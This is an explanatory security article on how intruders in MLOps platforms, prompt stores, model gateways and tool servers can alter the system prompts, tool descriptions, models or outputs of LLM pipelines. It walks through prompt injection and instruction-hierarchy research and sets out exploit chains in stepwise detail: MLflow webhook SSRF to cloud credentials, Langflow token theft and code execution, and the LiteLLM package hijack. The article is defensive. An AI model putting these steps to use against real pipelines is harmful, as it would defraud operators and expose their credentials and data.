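# How compromised MLOps tools and plugins let attackers manipulate LLM pipelines

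## The parts of an LLM pipeline and what each one trusts

An LLM pipeline is the chain of components that assembles the input of a large language model (LLM), calls the model and acts on its output. Companies build these pipelines to answer customers, search documents or decide routine cases. Some components belong to an MLOps platform, such as MLflow, Kubeflow or Azure Machine Learning, which a company uses to track, store, train and deploy its models. Others are gateways, plugins and databases that the application contacts while it runs. An attacker who breaks into one of these components can steal from it, and can also change the instructions, documents or traffic that determine how the model interprets its input and what the application does with the answer.

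Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, tried to measure how much surrounds the model. They collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and programs, and traced them to 109,211 models, 2,474 datasets and 8,862 software libraries. The model count is less alarming than it looks, because the applications declared only 2,975 models and the rest are ancestors or descendants of these through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The library count is better evidence of how much surrounds the model, since developers listed 6,089 libraries and those pulled in another 2,773. None of these counts includes the servers that run beside an application, which hold most of the credentials.

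### One claim and seven components

In this hypothetical example, an insurer's assistant scores 1,000 claims a day for fraud on a scale from 0 to 1. Claims that score above 0.7 go to a human investigator. If a small claim scores below 0.7, the assistant can pay it on its own through a payment tool. The insurer has fine-tuned an open-weight model (one whose files anyone may download) and runs it on its own machines, with a commercial provider's model as a backup.

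When a customer files a claim for a dented car door, it goes first to the **workflow builder**, a tool such as Langflow in which staff connect and run the steps of an LLM application. The workflow contains the order of the steps and the 0.7 threshold. Its first step fetches the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, from the **prompt store**. Databricks' *Use prompts in deployed applications*, a guide to a feature still in beta, recommends loading prompts by alias, a movable label such as "production". When staff point the alias at another version, the live prompt changes without a change to the application's code. Microsoft says an application keeps a prompt loaded this way for 60 seconds by default. If 1,000 claims arrive evenly over a day, one comes every 86 seconds, so a moved alias would normally apply to the next claim.

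The workflow then queries the **retrieval index**, a searchable store of passages from policy documents and past claims, and takes the closest matches. It also contacts the **tool server**, a program that offers functions an LLM application can call, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such connections. The tool server returns a list of tools, each with a tool description, which is the text a model reads to learn what the tool does and when to use it.

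All of this goes to the **model gateway**, a server that holds provider keys and forwards requests to models. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes the steps in one such gateway. The gateway looks up the application's virtual key, which stands in for the real provider key, first in a cache and then in its database, and applies rate limits. A router picks a deployment from the group that shares the requested model name, and the gateway translates the request into that provider's format and sends it. If the call fails, the router retries within the group, then moves to the next group on its fallback list. The application therefore requests a model by name, but the gateway's settings determine which model it reaches.

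Normally the insurer's own model answers, and its files come from the **tracker with registry**. The tracker records training experiments, and the model registry stores the resulting versions and records which one is in production. *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a study of six open-source platforms by the security company JFrog, describes the registry as the "single source of truth" for an organisation's models. The registry also holds the insurer's chat template, the small program that turns instructions and messages into the text sequence a model reads.

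The model returns a score of 0.12 and a call to the payment tool. The workflow checks the score against 0.7 and passes the call to the tool server, which makes the payment. Meanwhile, the gateway copies the exchange to the **log store**, where staff look for errors. LiteLLM can send such records to tools like Langfuse, and leaves the operator to remove message text or details of the key.

| Component | Reads | Writes | Credentials it holds |
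|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker with registry | Training results, uploaded model files | Model versions, the "production" label | Cloud storage role, database password |
| Workflow builder | The claim, prompt, retrieved text, model's answer | Model requests, tool calls, referrals to investigators | Virtual key, logins for the prompt store, index and tool server |
| Model gateway | Every request and every answer in full | Forwarded requests, returned answers, spending records, logs | Provider keys, master key, database password |
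| Tool server | Arguments of each tool call | Tool descriptions, results, payments | Logins for the claims database and payment system |
| Retrieval index | Documents, search queries | Matching passages | Login for the document archive |
| Prompt store | Edits by staff | The current system prompt | Database password |
| Log store | Copies of requests and answers | Records that staff use for debugging and testing | Database password, plus any secret that appears in a logged message |

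The seven parts are roles, and one machine can fill several of them. MLflow's *Architecture Overview* describes workspaces that group experiments, registered models, prompts and files on a shared server, with optional permissions for each workspace. According to MLflow's *Artifact Stores*, when the server relays files, an administrator sets up one cloud access role, and every user who can reach the server gets the files through it. An outsider who obtains a junior analyst's login may therefore get the same access to storage as the server.

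A prompt store may not separate read access from write access. Databricks lists the same three permissions, including one to manage the schema, for viewing prompts as for creating them. If that list is taken literally, an application that only needs to load its prompt holds a credential that could also replace the prompt. At the gateway, the most powerful credential is the master key, which LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* describes as the administrator's key and the one used to create other keys.

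Here, a component trusts another when it acts on what it receives from it without checking. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) draws on 116 papers to list the assumptions at each layer. The memory layer treats retrieved passages as reliable context, and the tool layer treats tool outputs as fact. Installed packages, tools and models are presumed benign. The audit layer relies on the logs being an accurate record of what the system did.

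### What an intruder can change

The model's output can be written as

y = f(T(s, d, r, x))

where f is the model, T the chat template, s the system prompt, d the tool descriptions, r the retrieved text and x the user's input, here the claim. The application acts on whatever text reaches it over the network. Call that y′; in a healthy pipeline y′ = y.

An intruder in the prompt store can change s, for example to make the model trust every invoice from one garage. An intruder in the tool server can change d, perhaps so that the model considers payment appropriate in more cases. An intruder with write access to the retrieval index controls r and can add invented precedents to the documents retrieved for the car door claim. The registry holds T and the weights of f, and anyone who can move its "production" label can replace the model that handles all 1,000 claims a day.

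The gateway is a second route to f, since its administrator chooses which models each name refers to. Changes there can take effect without a new release. LiteLLM's *YAML configuration* describes a mode in which the gateway takes any settings missing from the configuration file from the database, applying them at start-up and at every refresh. It rejects changes to settings that the file declares. LiteLLM also lets administrators add MCP tools at the gateway, so an intruder there can reach d as well. Because the answer passes back through the gateway, an intruder can also leave every input intact and change a score of 0.83 to 0.38, so that the investigator never sees the claim. An intruder in the workflow builder can do much of this and also change the threshold.

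In every one of these cases x stays exactly the same, so a filter that scans incoming claims for suspicious instructions will find none. Chu's general proposition is that a control that reads only one layer has no better than its baseline chance of detecting a payload that sits wholly in another. This is close to true by definition, because the proof assumes that the layers share no content. It is still a useful test of any proposed defence, which must read s to detect a change in s.

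### How this differs from prompt injection

Most writing on attacks against LLM applications concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the model will process. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) distinguishes direct injection, where the application's user types the instructions, from indirect injection, where they arrive in a web page or a tool's output. In both cases the attacker is outside the pipeline. A fraudster who hides a sentence in the repair estimate attached to a claim can influence x, or r if the insurer later indexes the estimate, but not s, T or f.

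Such text reaches the model as data, but the boundary between data and instructions is not always clear. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email asking when a company will release its next product. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the email is just content to summarize. If the user asks the assistant to reply to new mail, the same email carries an implied request to disclose the date, which may conflict with the operator's rules. Injection exploits this ambiguity. The attacker needs the model to mistake low-ranking text for an instruction and follow it instead of the operator's.

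Chu traces every tool-layer attack in the survey to this mistake, in which the system treats its least trusted source as an authority, and calls it principal trust inversion. An intruder in the prompt store doesn't depend on that mistake, because the model correctly gives the system prompt authority even though someone other than the operator has written it. The altered prompt also affects every claim until somebody restores it and leaves no trace in any of them, whereas the fraudster's hidden sentence affects only the claim it came with and stays in the file for an investigator to find.

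The model processes a passage in the retrieval index the same way whether a fraudster added it through an ordinary upload or an intruder wrote it there directly. However, an intruder with write access can also remove legitimate passages.

### Why models give operator text more weight

A model receives one sequence of text, which the chat template divides with special markers into system messages, user messages, the model's own earlier replies and tool outputs. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2024 that models treated all of these as equally authoritative, as if a computer ran every program with administrator rights. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source. When a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher-ranking one, the model was meant to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if no such answer made sense. Their scheme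 assumes that only the application's developer can supply system messages.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, give the rule a precise form. The order now runs system, developer, user, tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers and Cᵢ the set that the i-th role's instructions permit, counting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

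Each role can narrow the set of outputs that the roles above it allow, but an instruction has no effect if no output in that set satisfies it. Suppose an altered system prompt caps the score for one garage at 0.3, and a claims handler writes in the user message that invoices with changed dates must score above 0.7. For that garage's invoices, a model that follows the rule perfectly will ignore the handler's instruction because the system prompt has already ruled out any score above 0.3.

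*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current methods assign privilege by the role label on each message, and that training fixes the list of roles. The model cannot check who wrote the text under a label. MLflow's own sample code loads a prompt from the registry and passes it on as the system message, so anyone who can write to that registry can speak as the operator. Both OpenAI papers place tool definitions in the system message and tool results at the bottom of the order, so a single tool server can supply text of both the highest and the lowest rank.

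Training a model to prioritize higher-ranked instructions works fairly well against outsiders. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini, with bounties for success, and the attackers broke the instruction hierarchy in 36.2% of tasks. The new training reduced that to 11.7%, and adding a second check on the model's output reduced it to 7.1%. But the tasks put hostile text only in lower-priority roles, because the higher-priority instruction is the standard for grading. The experiment therefore cannot measure what happens when the top message is hostile. Since the training teaches the model to favor that message, better training should make it follow a tampered system prompt more reliably, and an output check based on the same prompt would pass the result.

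Models usually give the system prompt extra weight, but not always. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give too much weight to a user's request relative to the system's instruction. Kariyappa and Suh used the system prompt to tell Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, to answer only in English, and later asked it for French. It followed the system prompt in 61.7% of trials after one harmless exchange and in none after eight. The conflict was deliberately simple, and the same model followed its safety rules at every conversation length they tried. An intruder who rewrites the system prompt therefore gains strong influence over the model's answers, but no guarantee that every answer will follow the new prompt.

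### The vocabulary of security reports

To change any of these terms, an intruder first needs a foothold, meaning initial access to a system that makes further steps possible. Public reports use a few standard labels for the flaws that can provide one. A CVE is a numbered public vulnerability. A severity score, usually on the CVSS scale from 0 to 10, rates how serious a flaw is, whether or not anyone has exploited it. KEV is the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of CVEs that it knows attackers have exploited. Remote code execution is a flaw that lets someone run commands on another person's or organization's server; in the insurer's workflow builder, it would expose every login in that row of the table. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests of their choosing, often to internal addresses they could not reach from outside, such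 as a prompt store.

CVE lists do not cover every vulnerability. JFrog separates implementation flaws, which should get a CVE and a patch, from inherent ones, which follow from how a format or process works and get neither. For instance, several common model formats can run code as soon as someone loads the file, and the insurer's registry may hold such files even if every listed CVE has been patched.

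## Entry through experiment trackers, model registries and training platforms

An MLOps platform is a good place for an intruder to start because it needs broad access to function. Data scientists use it to run their own code on company machines, and the model files it loads can also contain code. It holds cloud credentials for fetching training data and storing finished models. Several popular platforms are also open to anyone who can reach them over the network, unless the operator adds a login.

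In a 2024 study, JFrog looked for weaknesses in six MLOps platforms and reported more than 20 CVEs to their developers. An update can usually fix an implementation flaw, but staff can avoid an inherent weakness only if they know about it.

### Models, datasets and notebooks that run code

JFrog illustrates inherent weaknesses with pickle, a Python format for saving objects to a file. Loading a pickle file can run any code placed in it, as Python's documentation warns. The general view is that a library function that openly unpickles any input doesn't merit a CVE, because the danger is well known and the developers usually couldn't remove it without breaking the function. JFrog worries that users of machine learning, a newer field, don't yet know which everyday actions carry the same risk.

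The most dangerous of these actions is loading a model, which in 2024 could run code in most formats, not only pickle. JFrog demonstrated this with a model in Keras H5, another common format, that opened the calculator on the computer that loaded it. At the insurer, a program embedded in the fraud model would start when the claims-scoring machine loaded the model from the registry. It would run with that machine's permissions before the model scored any claims.

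Someone with permission to change a stored model can use it to run programs on production machines. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson point out that code added to a model runs both where a company trains its models and where it uses them. They work for X-Force Red, an IBM team that tests companies' security by simulating attacks. They also cite a real attack in which someone modified over 100 models on Hugging Face to include a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's machine and waits for commands.

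Datasets can carry code too, but JFrog found only one library that ran it. In 2024, the Hugging Face Datasets library ran a Python script from the dataset's repository by default. An engineer who wrote two lines of code to download a table of test questions could end up running a stranger's program.

A Jupyter notebook is a web page where a data scientist writes blocks of code, runs them and sees the output underneath. The output can include JavaScript, which Jupyter doesn't isolate from the rest of the page. Because the page can run Python on the machine that hosts the notebook, a malicious script in the output can add a new block of Python and run it there.

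Cross-site scripting (XSS) flaws let an attacker run a script in someone else's browser. Such a script normally has limited reach, but in a notebook it can run code on the notebook's host. JFrog found an XSS flaw, CVE-2024-27132, in MLflow's client library. MLflow didn't filter the output of recipes, which are settings files in a format that should be safe to open, so a malicious recipe could emit a script. If a data scientist ran that recipe in a notebook, the attacker's code ran on the host. MLflow's developers can add the missing filter, but the behavior is inherent to the notebook, so the next XSS flaw in another library will have the same effect. JFrog advises assuming that any XSS flaw in a machine learning library could allow code execution.

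### Platforms that start without a login

Many platforms let users define a pipeline in Python that trains a new model whenever the data changes, evaluates it and puts it into production. Anyone who can create such a pipeline can run code on the platform, which JFrog calls remote code execution "as a feature". This is reasonable if the platform authenticates users, but JFrog found that the default configurations of Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow let anyone with network access run any code. The developers expected customers to keep the platform on a fully trusted network or add their own authentication.

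JFrog lists missing authentication among the implementation flaws. That is debatable, because a developer who expects customers to add their own login may not consider its absence a flaw. Later fixes to MLflow closed individual flaws, but the default server still has no authentication, according to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-64849*, a copy of a 2026 MLflow advisory. The access checks for some functions are in an optional plugin that an administrator has to turn on.

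Turning on MLflow's login has not always kept outsiders out. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* lists a flaw that, under one server setup, made MLflow check logins only for its gateway functions. Outsiders could still submit jobs, read their results and cancel them. They could also reach the interface that receives traces, which are records of what an application did. An outsider might therefore have been able to add false traces to those a company uses to debug its assistant.

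### CVE-2026-64849: reading internal addresses through MLflow

The consequences of an open default became clear in August 2026, when CISA added the MLflow flaw CVE-2026-64849 to KEV. The flaw allows server-side request forgery through the webhook feature of MLflow's model registry. A webhook is a web address that a server notifies when something happens. The insurer could use one to post a message in its staff chat whenever someone registers a new version of the fraud model. MLflow also has a test function that immediately sends a sample notification and shows the user the reply.

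The danger is that the server can reach internal addresses that a firewall hides from outsiders. If the insurer runs MLflow on a rented cloud machine, one of these addresses is the cloud metadata service, which gives programs on the machine temporary credentials to use the cloud account without a stored password. The service generally treats requests from the machine as legitimate. An outsider who can choose where MLflow sends its test message can therefore send it to the metadata service, which may answer.

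MLflow's developers had already tried to prevent this. *CVE-2026-2393*, in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes an earlier flaw in which versions before 3.9.0 accepted any webhook address without checking it. According to Endor Labs, version 3.10.0 added a check that looked up the address and rejected it if it was not public.

The guard checked the address the user entered, but not where the message finally went. A web server can answer a request with a redirect to another address, and MLflow followed redirects without checking the new destination. A harmless-looking public address could therefore pass the guard and then redirect MLflow to an internal one. MLflow also looked up the address a second time when it made the connection. Someone who controlled the address's entry in the domain name system (DNS) could change it between the two lookups, so that MLflow connected to an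 internal address the guard had not checked. This technique is known as DNS rebinding.

The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker reaches an MLflow server that has no login and registers a webhook with a public address they control.
2. They use the test function. The guard approves the public address, and MLflow sends the message.
3. The attacker's address redirects MLflow to the metadata service, which returns a temporary credential for the machine's cloud role.
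4. MLflow shows this reply to the attacker as the result of the test.
5. The attacker uses the credential directly with the cloud provider and no longer needs MLflow.

The attacker's access depends on the credential's role. If the insurer's server relays model files through one shared cloud role, as described earlier, the attacker can fetch any file the server can, including the fraud model and its chat template. If the role can also write to that storage, the attacker may be able to replace those files.

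The person who reported the flaw confirmed most of this chain on version 3.13.0 with default settings. They had no cloud deployment, so they placed a made-up secret on a local service and read it through MLflow. The test strongly suggests, but does not prove, that an attacker could steal a real cloud credential. The theft would work only if the metadata service answers a simple request without further proof, which depends on the provider and its settings.

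The flaw also gave attackers a limited ability to write to internal systems. With certain redirects, MLflow resent its original message to the new address instead of just fetching a page. The attacker couldn't read the reply, but some internal management tools act on any message they receive, and the advisory gives examples in which this would stop a service or shut down an application. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the public record of the flaw, gives an official severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which doesn't count such shutdowns because it is based on a high impact on confidentiality, a low one on integrity and none on availability.

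That score also assumes that the attacker needs no login. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) gives a later, narrower description, in which this is true only for servers without authentication. When MLflow's built-in login is turned on, the test function requires valid credentials, and the flaw does not bypass them. A company with the login enabled still had the bug, but an attacker needed a stolen or existing account to exploit it.

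Version 3.15.0 closed the gap by moving the check to after MLflow opens the connection. If the address it has reached is internal, MLflow stops before sending anything. Each redirect opens a new connection, so the same check covers it. In September 2026, the developers released version 3.16.0 to close four more bypasses that other researchers had reported. These used newer-style internet addresses (IPv6) that contain an older-style internal address, which the check had failed to recognize. According to the advisory, operators on networks that use such addresses should install 3.16.0 or later.

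A researcher reported the flaw privately on June 12, 2026. A second researcher found it independently and described it in a public issue on June 26, but the CVE record did not appear until August 17. This gave attackers an opportunity, because the flaw was public for 52 days during which a company that relied on CVE alerts would have received no warning.

CISA's entry in the MITRE record dates the KEV listing to August 19, two days after publication, and lists exploitation as "active" and automatable. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) gives the same KEV date. According to The Drop Times' *Actively Exploited MLflow Flaw Can Expose Cloud Credentials*, US federal agencies covered by the order had until September 2 to deal with the flaw. These notices establish that someone used the flaw against real systems, but they don't identify a victim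 or describe what the attackers took, so they aren't evidence that anyone altered a model this way.

### What a stolen token or key opens

An attacker with a stolen but valid credential doesn't need a software flaw. Hawkins and Thompson of IBM studied what such an attacker can do on three commercial platforms. They note that attackers commonly find credentials on shared drives, internal websites and employees' computers, or trick people into handing them over. All three of their scenarios are demonstrations, not reports of real break-ins.

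| Platform | How the attacker gets the credential | Credential | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | Tricks a data scientist into approving a login that the attacker started | The data scientist's Azure access token | Any models available to that user |
| BigML | Finds a key in public source code, for example on GitHub | The organization's API key | Private datasets |
| Google Cloud Vertex AI | Infects one employee's computer, gains higher privileges and moves to a machine learning engineer's workstation | The engineer's Google Cloud access token | Any models the engineer can access |

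The BigML path is much easier than the Vertex AI path, because the attacker only has to find a key that a developer published by mistake. The Vertex AI attacker first has to get through much of the company's network, and at that point would already be a serious threat to the company even without touching a model.

Once the attacker has the credential, the steps are almost the same on all three platforms. Hawkins and Thompson built a tool, MLOKit, that carries them out on each one. It checks that the credential works, lists the projects the credential gives access to, lists the datasets and models inside them, and downloads the ones the user selects. On Vertex AI, the tool first exports the model to cloud storage that can be accessed with the credential, then copies the files from there.

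Each of these steps uses a normal function of the platform, so the vendor has nothing to patch. The theft is also hard to notice, because a data scientist who downloads a model for legitimate reasons sends much the same requests. Hawkins and Thompson found few public detection rules for this kind of misuse. They released MLOKit, which attackers can also download, so that companies could rehearse the attacks and write such rules.

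Direct access also makes theft far easier. Earlier academic work on BigML showed how an outsider could reconstruct a model by sending it queries and studying the predictions, but an attacker with a stolen key can download the model. The training data may be more valuable than the model, since it can contain personal details, health records or passwords. The insurer's training data would include past claims and the investigators' conclusions about which were fraudulent. A fraudster could use those to learn what the model looks for without changing anything in the pipeline.

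An MLOps platform can itself leak credentials. Hawkins and Thompson mention earlier research by Nitesh Surana of Trend Micro, who found that Azure Machine Learning had written some credentials in plain text to a workspace's storage (CVE-2023-23382). An attacker who could read the storage folder could then have gained access to whatever those credentials protected.

### The Kubeflow audit

Kubeflow is a set of open-source tools for training, storing and running models on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Many users often share one cluster, so Kubeflow has to protect them from each other as well as from outsiders. In *Kubeflow Security Audit*, Korczynski and Korczynski (2025) examined six Kubeflow projects in August and September 2025: Pipelines, Model Registry, Notebooks, Spark Operator, Trainer and Katib, which tunes training settings automatically.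 The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubeflow, paid for the audit.

The two auditors reported 14 findings. They scored each from 1 to 5 for exposure and from 1 to 5 for potential harm, then added the scores. Only a total of 10 counts as critical.

| Severity | Number | Subject of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | Build systems of Pipelines and Trainer; missing authentication in Katib and Notebooks |
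| Moderate | 7 | Two cases of SSRF, two path errors, a crash through oversized files, missing network policies, exposed diagnostic data |
| Low | 2 | Weak checks on container image names; a crash through a malicious archive |
| Informational | 2 | A private key in the source code; crashes in another project's library |

Two of the critical findings concern the developers' own build systems, not a running copy of Kubeflow. These systems automatically test code changes that people propose. In Pipelines, the system inserted text chosen by the proposer into a command without sanitizing it, so an outsider could run commands there. In Trainer, it ran the proposer's code while a secret access token was available. The auditors presumed that this token could write to the repository, which would let an outsider take it over. The attacker could then try to slip code into a future release and reach every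 company that installs it. This route to the insurer is less direct than a flaw in its own server, but it could affect far more companies.

The third critical finding would matter more to someone running Kubeflow, but it is the least certain. Parts of Katib and Notebooks were meant to confirm that a request came from a logged-in user, but the code only checked whether the request included a user name. Anyone who could send requests directly to these services could act as another user by putting that user's name in the request. The auditors found this late and ran out of time to assess it. They rated it critical because it needed follow-up and warned that the severity could change significantly. A separate login service in front of Kubeflow could prevent the attack if it replaced any name supplied from outside and nobody could bypass it.

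Kubeflow Pipelines also had a weakness much like MLflow's. Users creating a pipeline can give a web address from which the server downloads the definition, but the server didn't restrict that address or check it again after a redirect. The auditors rated this flaw as moderate, whereas MLflow's scored 9.3. The scales differ, but much of the gap comes from who could use each flaw. An attacker needed permission to create pipelines in Kubeflow, while MLflow's default server let in anyone who could reach it.

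The path errors show how access to storage can become access to a machine. Cloud storage allows almost any characters in a file name, including those that mean "go up one folder". KServe, a related tool that loads models and makes them available to applications, used these names to decide where to save downloaded files. Someone who could edit the storage could therefore place a file outside the model folder and overwrite what was there. In a test, the auditors replaced a mock version of a system's password file. Pipelines had a similar error. (KServe was not among the six projects in the audit's official scope, so the auditors evidently followed the problem beyond it.)

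The intruder needs no account on the cluster for this attack. A cloud credential stolen through MLflow would be enough if it allowed writing to the storage from which KServe or Pipelines loads files. The auditors make a similar point about the model registry, which may trust whatever its cloud storage returns, so someone who controls the storage could replace a model without logging in to Kubeflow.

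The audit also used an automated tool to grade each project's development practices, and scores ranged from 5.6 out of 10 for Notebooks to 7.7 for Model Registry. Code review was strong almost everywhere, but nearly all the projects failed to pin their dependencies (outside components) to exact versions. A malicious update to one of those components could then enter Kubeflow without anyone choosing to install it. Katib's dependency files also listed 34 packages with known vulnerabilities, although the tool doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit any of them through Katib.

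When the audit was published in September 2025, its summary listed all 14 findings as "Reported", but the detailed entries marked two as dealt with. The developers had fixed Model Registry's exposed diagnostic data, which could have helped an attacker plan further steps. The other finding was the private key, which may have been used only for testing. None of the three critical findings had a recorded fix at that point.

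Later releases addressed at least one more problem the auditors had found, which was that 19 components in a standard installation had no network policy, a rule limiting which other programs a component can communicate with. Kubeflow's announcement for version 26.03 lists network policy fixes in five areas, which together contain 14 of those 19 components. CNCF's *Kubeflow Unveils New Cloud Native Innovations to Supercharge AI* (2026) adds that Pipelines can now run under Kubernetes' "Restricted" security policies. This should limit what an intruder can do after taking over a Pipelines component, but it doesn't correct the individual flaws.

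In August 2026, Kubeflow reached "graduated" status, CNCF's label for its mature projects. CNCF (2026) cites a completed third-party security audit as one of the steps toward graduation. Companies choosing a platform can take this as evidence that outsiders have examined the code. But the developers may not have fixed every problem the audit found, so operators still have to check each finding against the version they run.

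## Entry through workflow builders and model gateways

Workflow builders and model gateways handle every request as it arrives, while trackers and registries mainly affect an LLM pipeline when someone trains or replaces a model. At the insurer, each claim passes through the workflow builder and the gateway before the model scores it, so an intruder in either one can affect the next claim.

Workflow builders attract intruders because their steps often include Python code, so one function without a proper login check can let a stranger run programs on the server. Model gateways attract them because they hold provider keys. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), the gateway LiteLLM can connect to more than 100 providers. The article also cites an estimate by Wiz, a cloud security company, that about a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM.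 Wiz based this on its own data, and its customers may use more AI tools than most companies do.

Workflow builders also store credentials, and the model gateway LiteLLM can start tool servers as programs on its own machine. An intruder may therefore find credentials in the builder and a way to run code in the gateway.

### Three ways to run code in Langflow

Each component in a Langflow workflow has Python code behind it, and users can write their own. Three flaws let outsiders use this ability.

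| Flaw | What Langflow wrongly trusted | Login needed | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code sent to a function that checks whether it is valid | None | Before 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Requests from any website that carried a user's login cookie | A logged-in user has to open the attacker's page | Up to 1.6.9 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | A workflow definition supplied by a visitor | None | Before 1.9.0 |

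The simplest of these flaws was CVE-2025-3248, in Langflow. A function that checked users' Python code for errors ran parts of that code, and anyone who could reach the server could call the function without logging in. The developers fixed this by requiring a login. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in May 2025, about a month after it was published.

A login helps only if an attacker can't borrow someone else's, which is what CVE-2025-34291 allowed. Browsers normally stop one website from using a visitor's login on another and reading the reply. Langflow's default settings switched off much of this protection, which made the following attack possible:

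1. A member of the insurer's staff logs in to Langflow and later opens a web page controlled by the attacker.
2. The page makes the browser send a request to Langflow. The browser attaches the employee's login cookie, because the cookie's settings allow this for requests from other sites.
3. Langflow treats the request as the employee's and returns a new access token. Its settings also let the attacker's page read the reply.
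4. The attacker uses the token to act as the employee and runs code through a function that Langflow offers to every logged-in user.

The employee doesn't type a password or approve anything. The attack may work even against a server that outsiders can't reach directly, because the requests come from a browser inside the company's network. The last step uses an intended feature of the builder, which is designed to run its users' code.

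CVE-2026-33017 is a vulnerability in Langflow's public workflows, which have to work without a login. A Langflow user can make a workflow public, for example so that the insurer's customers can ask questions about their policies. When a visitor uses it, Langflow turns the workflow's stored definition into a running program. But the function that did this also accepted a different definition from the visitor and used that instead. Because a definition contains Python code, the visitor could choose what code the server ran. The attack took a single request, according to the security company Sysdig (2026).

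To fix this flaw, Langflow had to ignore any workflow definition a visitor sent and build only the stored one. Requiring a login, the remedy for the first flaw, would have broken public workflows.

The Langflow advisory appeared on March 17, 2026. Within 20 hours, before anyone had published a working demonstration, Sysdig recorded the first attempts on its honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) adds that an attacker first stole sensitive data shortly before the 25-hour mark. The honeypot activity shows that attackers were searching for vulnerable servers, but not how many real companies lost data.

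According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on March 25 and set an April 8 deadline for fixing it. An organization that waited for the listing would have started work a week after the first attacks, and one that took until the deadline would have been exposed for 22 days.

### The LiteLLM package hijack of March 2026

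Attackers who can change gateway software before a company installs it don't need to find the company's gateway on the internet. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP did this to LiteLLM, which most users install from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python software.

The group's route to LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source scanner for known vulnerabilities. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign hit Trivy and several other targets before it reached PyPI. Each theft of developers' credentials could give the group access to another project.

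LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in the automated system that tested and published their software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, list three weaknesses in that system. They are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, and they present this as their current understanding of the attack:

- The system didn't pin Trivy to a known version, so it could fetch a compromised one automatically.
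- Every step ran in the same environment, so a scanner could read credentials intended for publishing.
- Those credentials included a PyPI token that stayed valid until someone replaced it.

The compromised scanner could read the PyPI token, and the attackers used the token to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They didn't have to change the source code on GitHub, where developers could have noticed, so a company that reviewed the public code that morning would have found nothing wrong.

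The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to addresses that resembled those of legitimate companies, but the malicious code started differently in each. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the code in 1.82.7 ran only when an application loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, so that version probably did not affect developers who used LiteLLM just to call models from a program.

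Version 1.82.8 removed that condition by adding a startup file that Python runs every time it starts, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM. Since the installer uses Python, installing the package was enough to trigger the theft.

A mistake in the startup file exposed the attack. The file launched a second copy of Python to steal data, but that copy ran the same startup file and launched another. The number of copies grew until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes this happening on one of the company's own computers, where a plugin in the code editor Cursor depended on LiteLLM and automatically installed the new version. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch.

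The bug in the attackers' code clearly made discovery much faster. Trend Micro goes further, arguing that with better code the attackers would have gone unnoticed and would still be stealing secrets. That is doubtful, because neither version had a matching release on GitHub and both contacted addresses that LiteLLM didn't own. Someone would probably have noticed one of these signs, though perhaps after days instead of hours.

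The attackers also tried to slow the response. FutureSearch reports that hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public GitHub discussion of the attack, and that the project owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned", suggesting that the attackers controlled that account too. A later FutureSearch analysis cites research by Rami McCarthy, who found a 76% overlap between the automated accounts and those that had earlier disrupted discussion of the Trivy attack.

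### How long the malicious versions were available

Published accounts differ by more than two hours on when PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions, which anyone who installed LiteLLM that day needed to know. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while an NHS Digital (2026) alert to British health organizations puts it at almost three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), written nine days after the attack, gives a figure between the two.

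| Account | End of exposure (UTC) | Duration | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 11:19 | About 40 minutes | Not stated |
| FutureSearch | 11:25 | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 13:11 if counted from the first upload, 13:24 if counted from the second | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| NHS Digital | 13:38 | 2 hours 59 minutes | Not stated |

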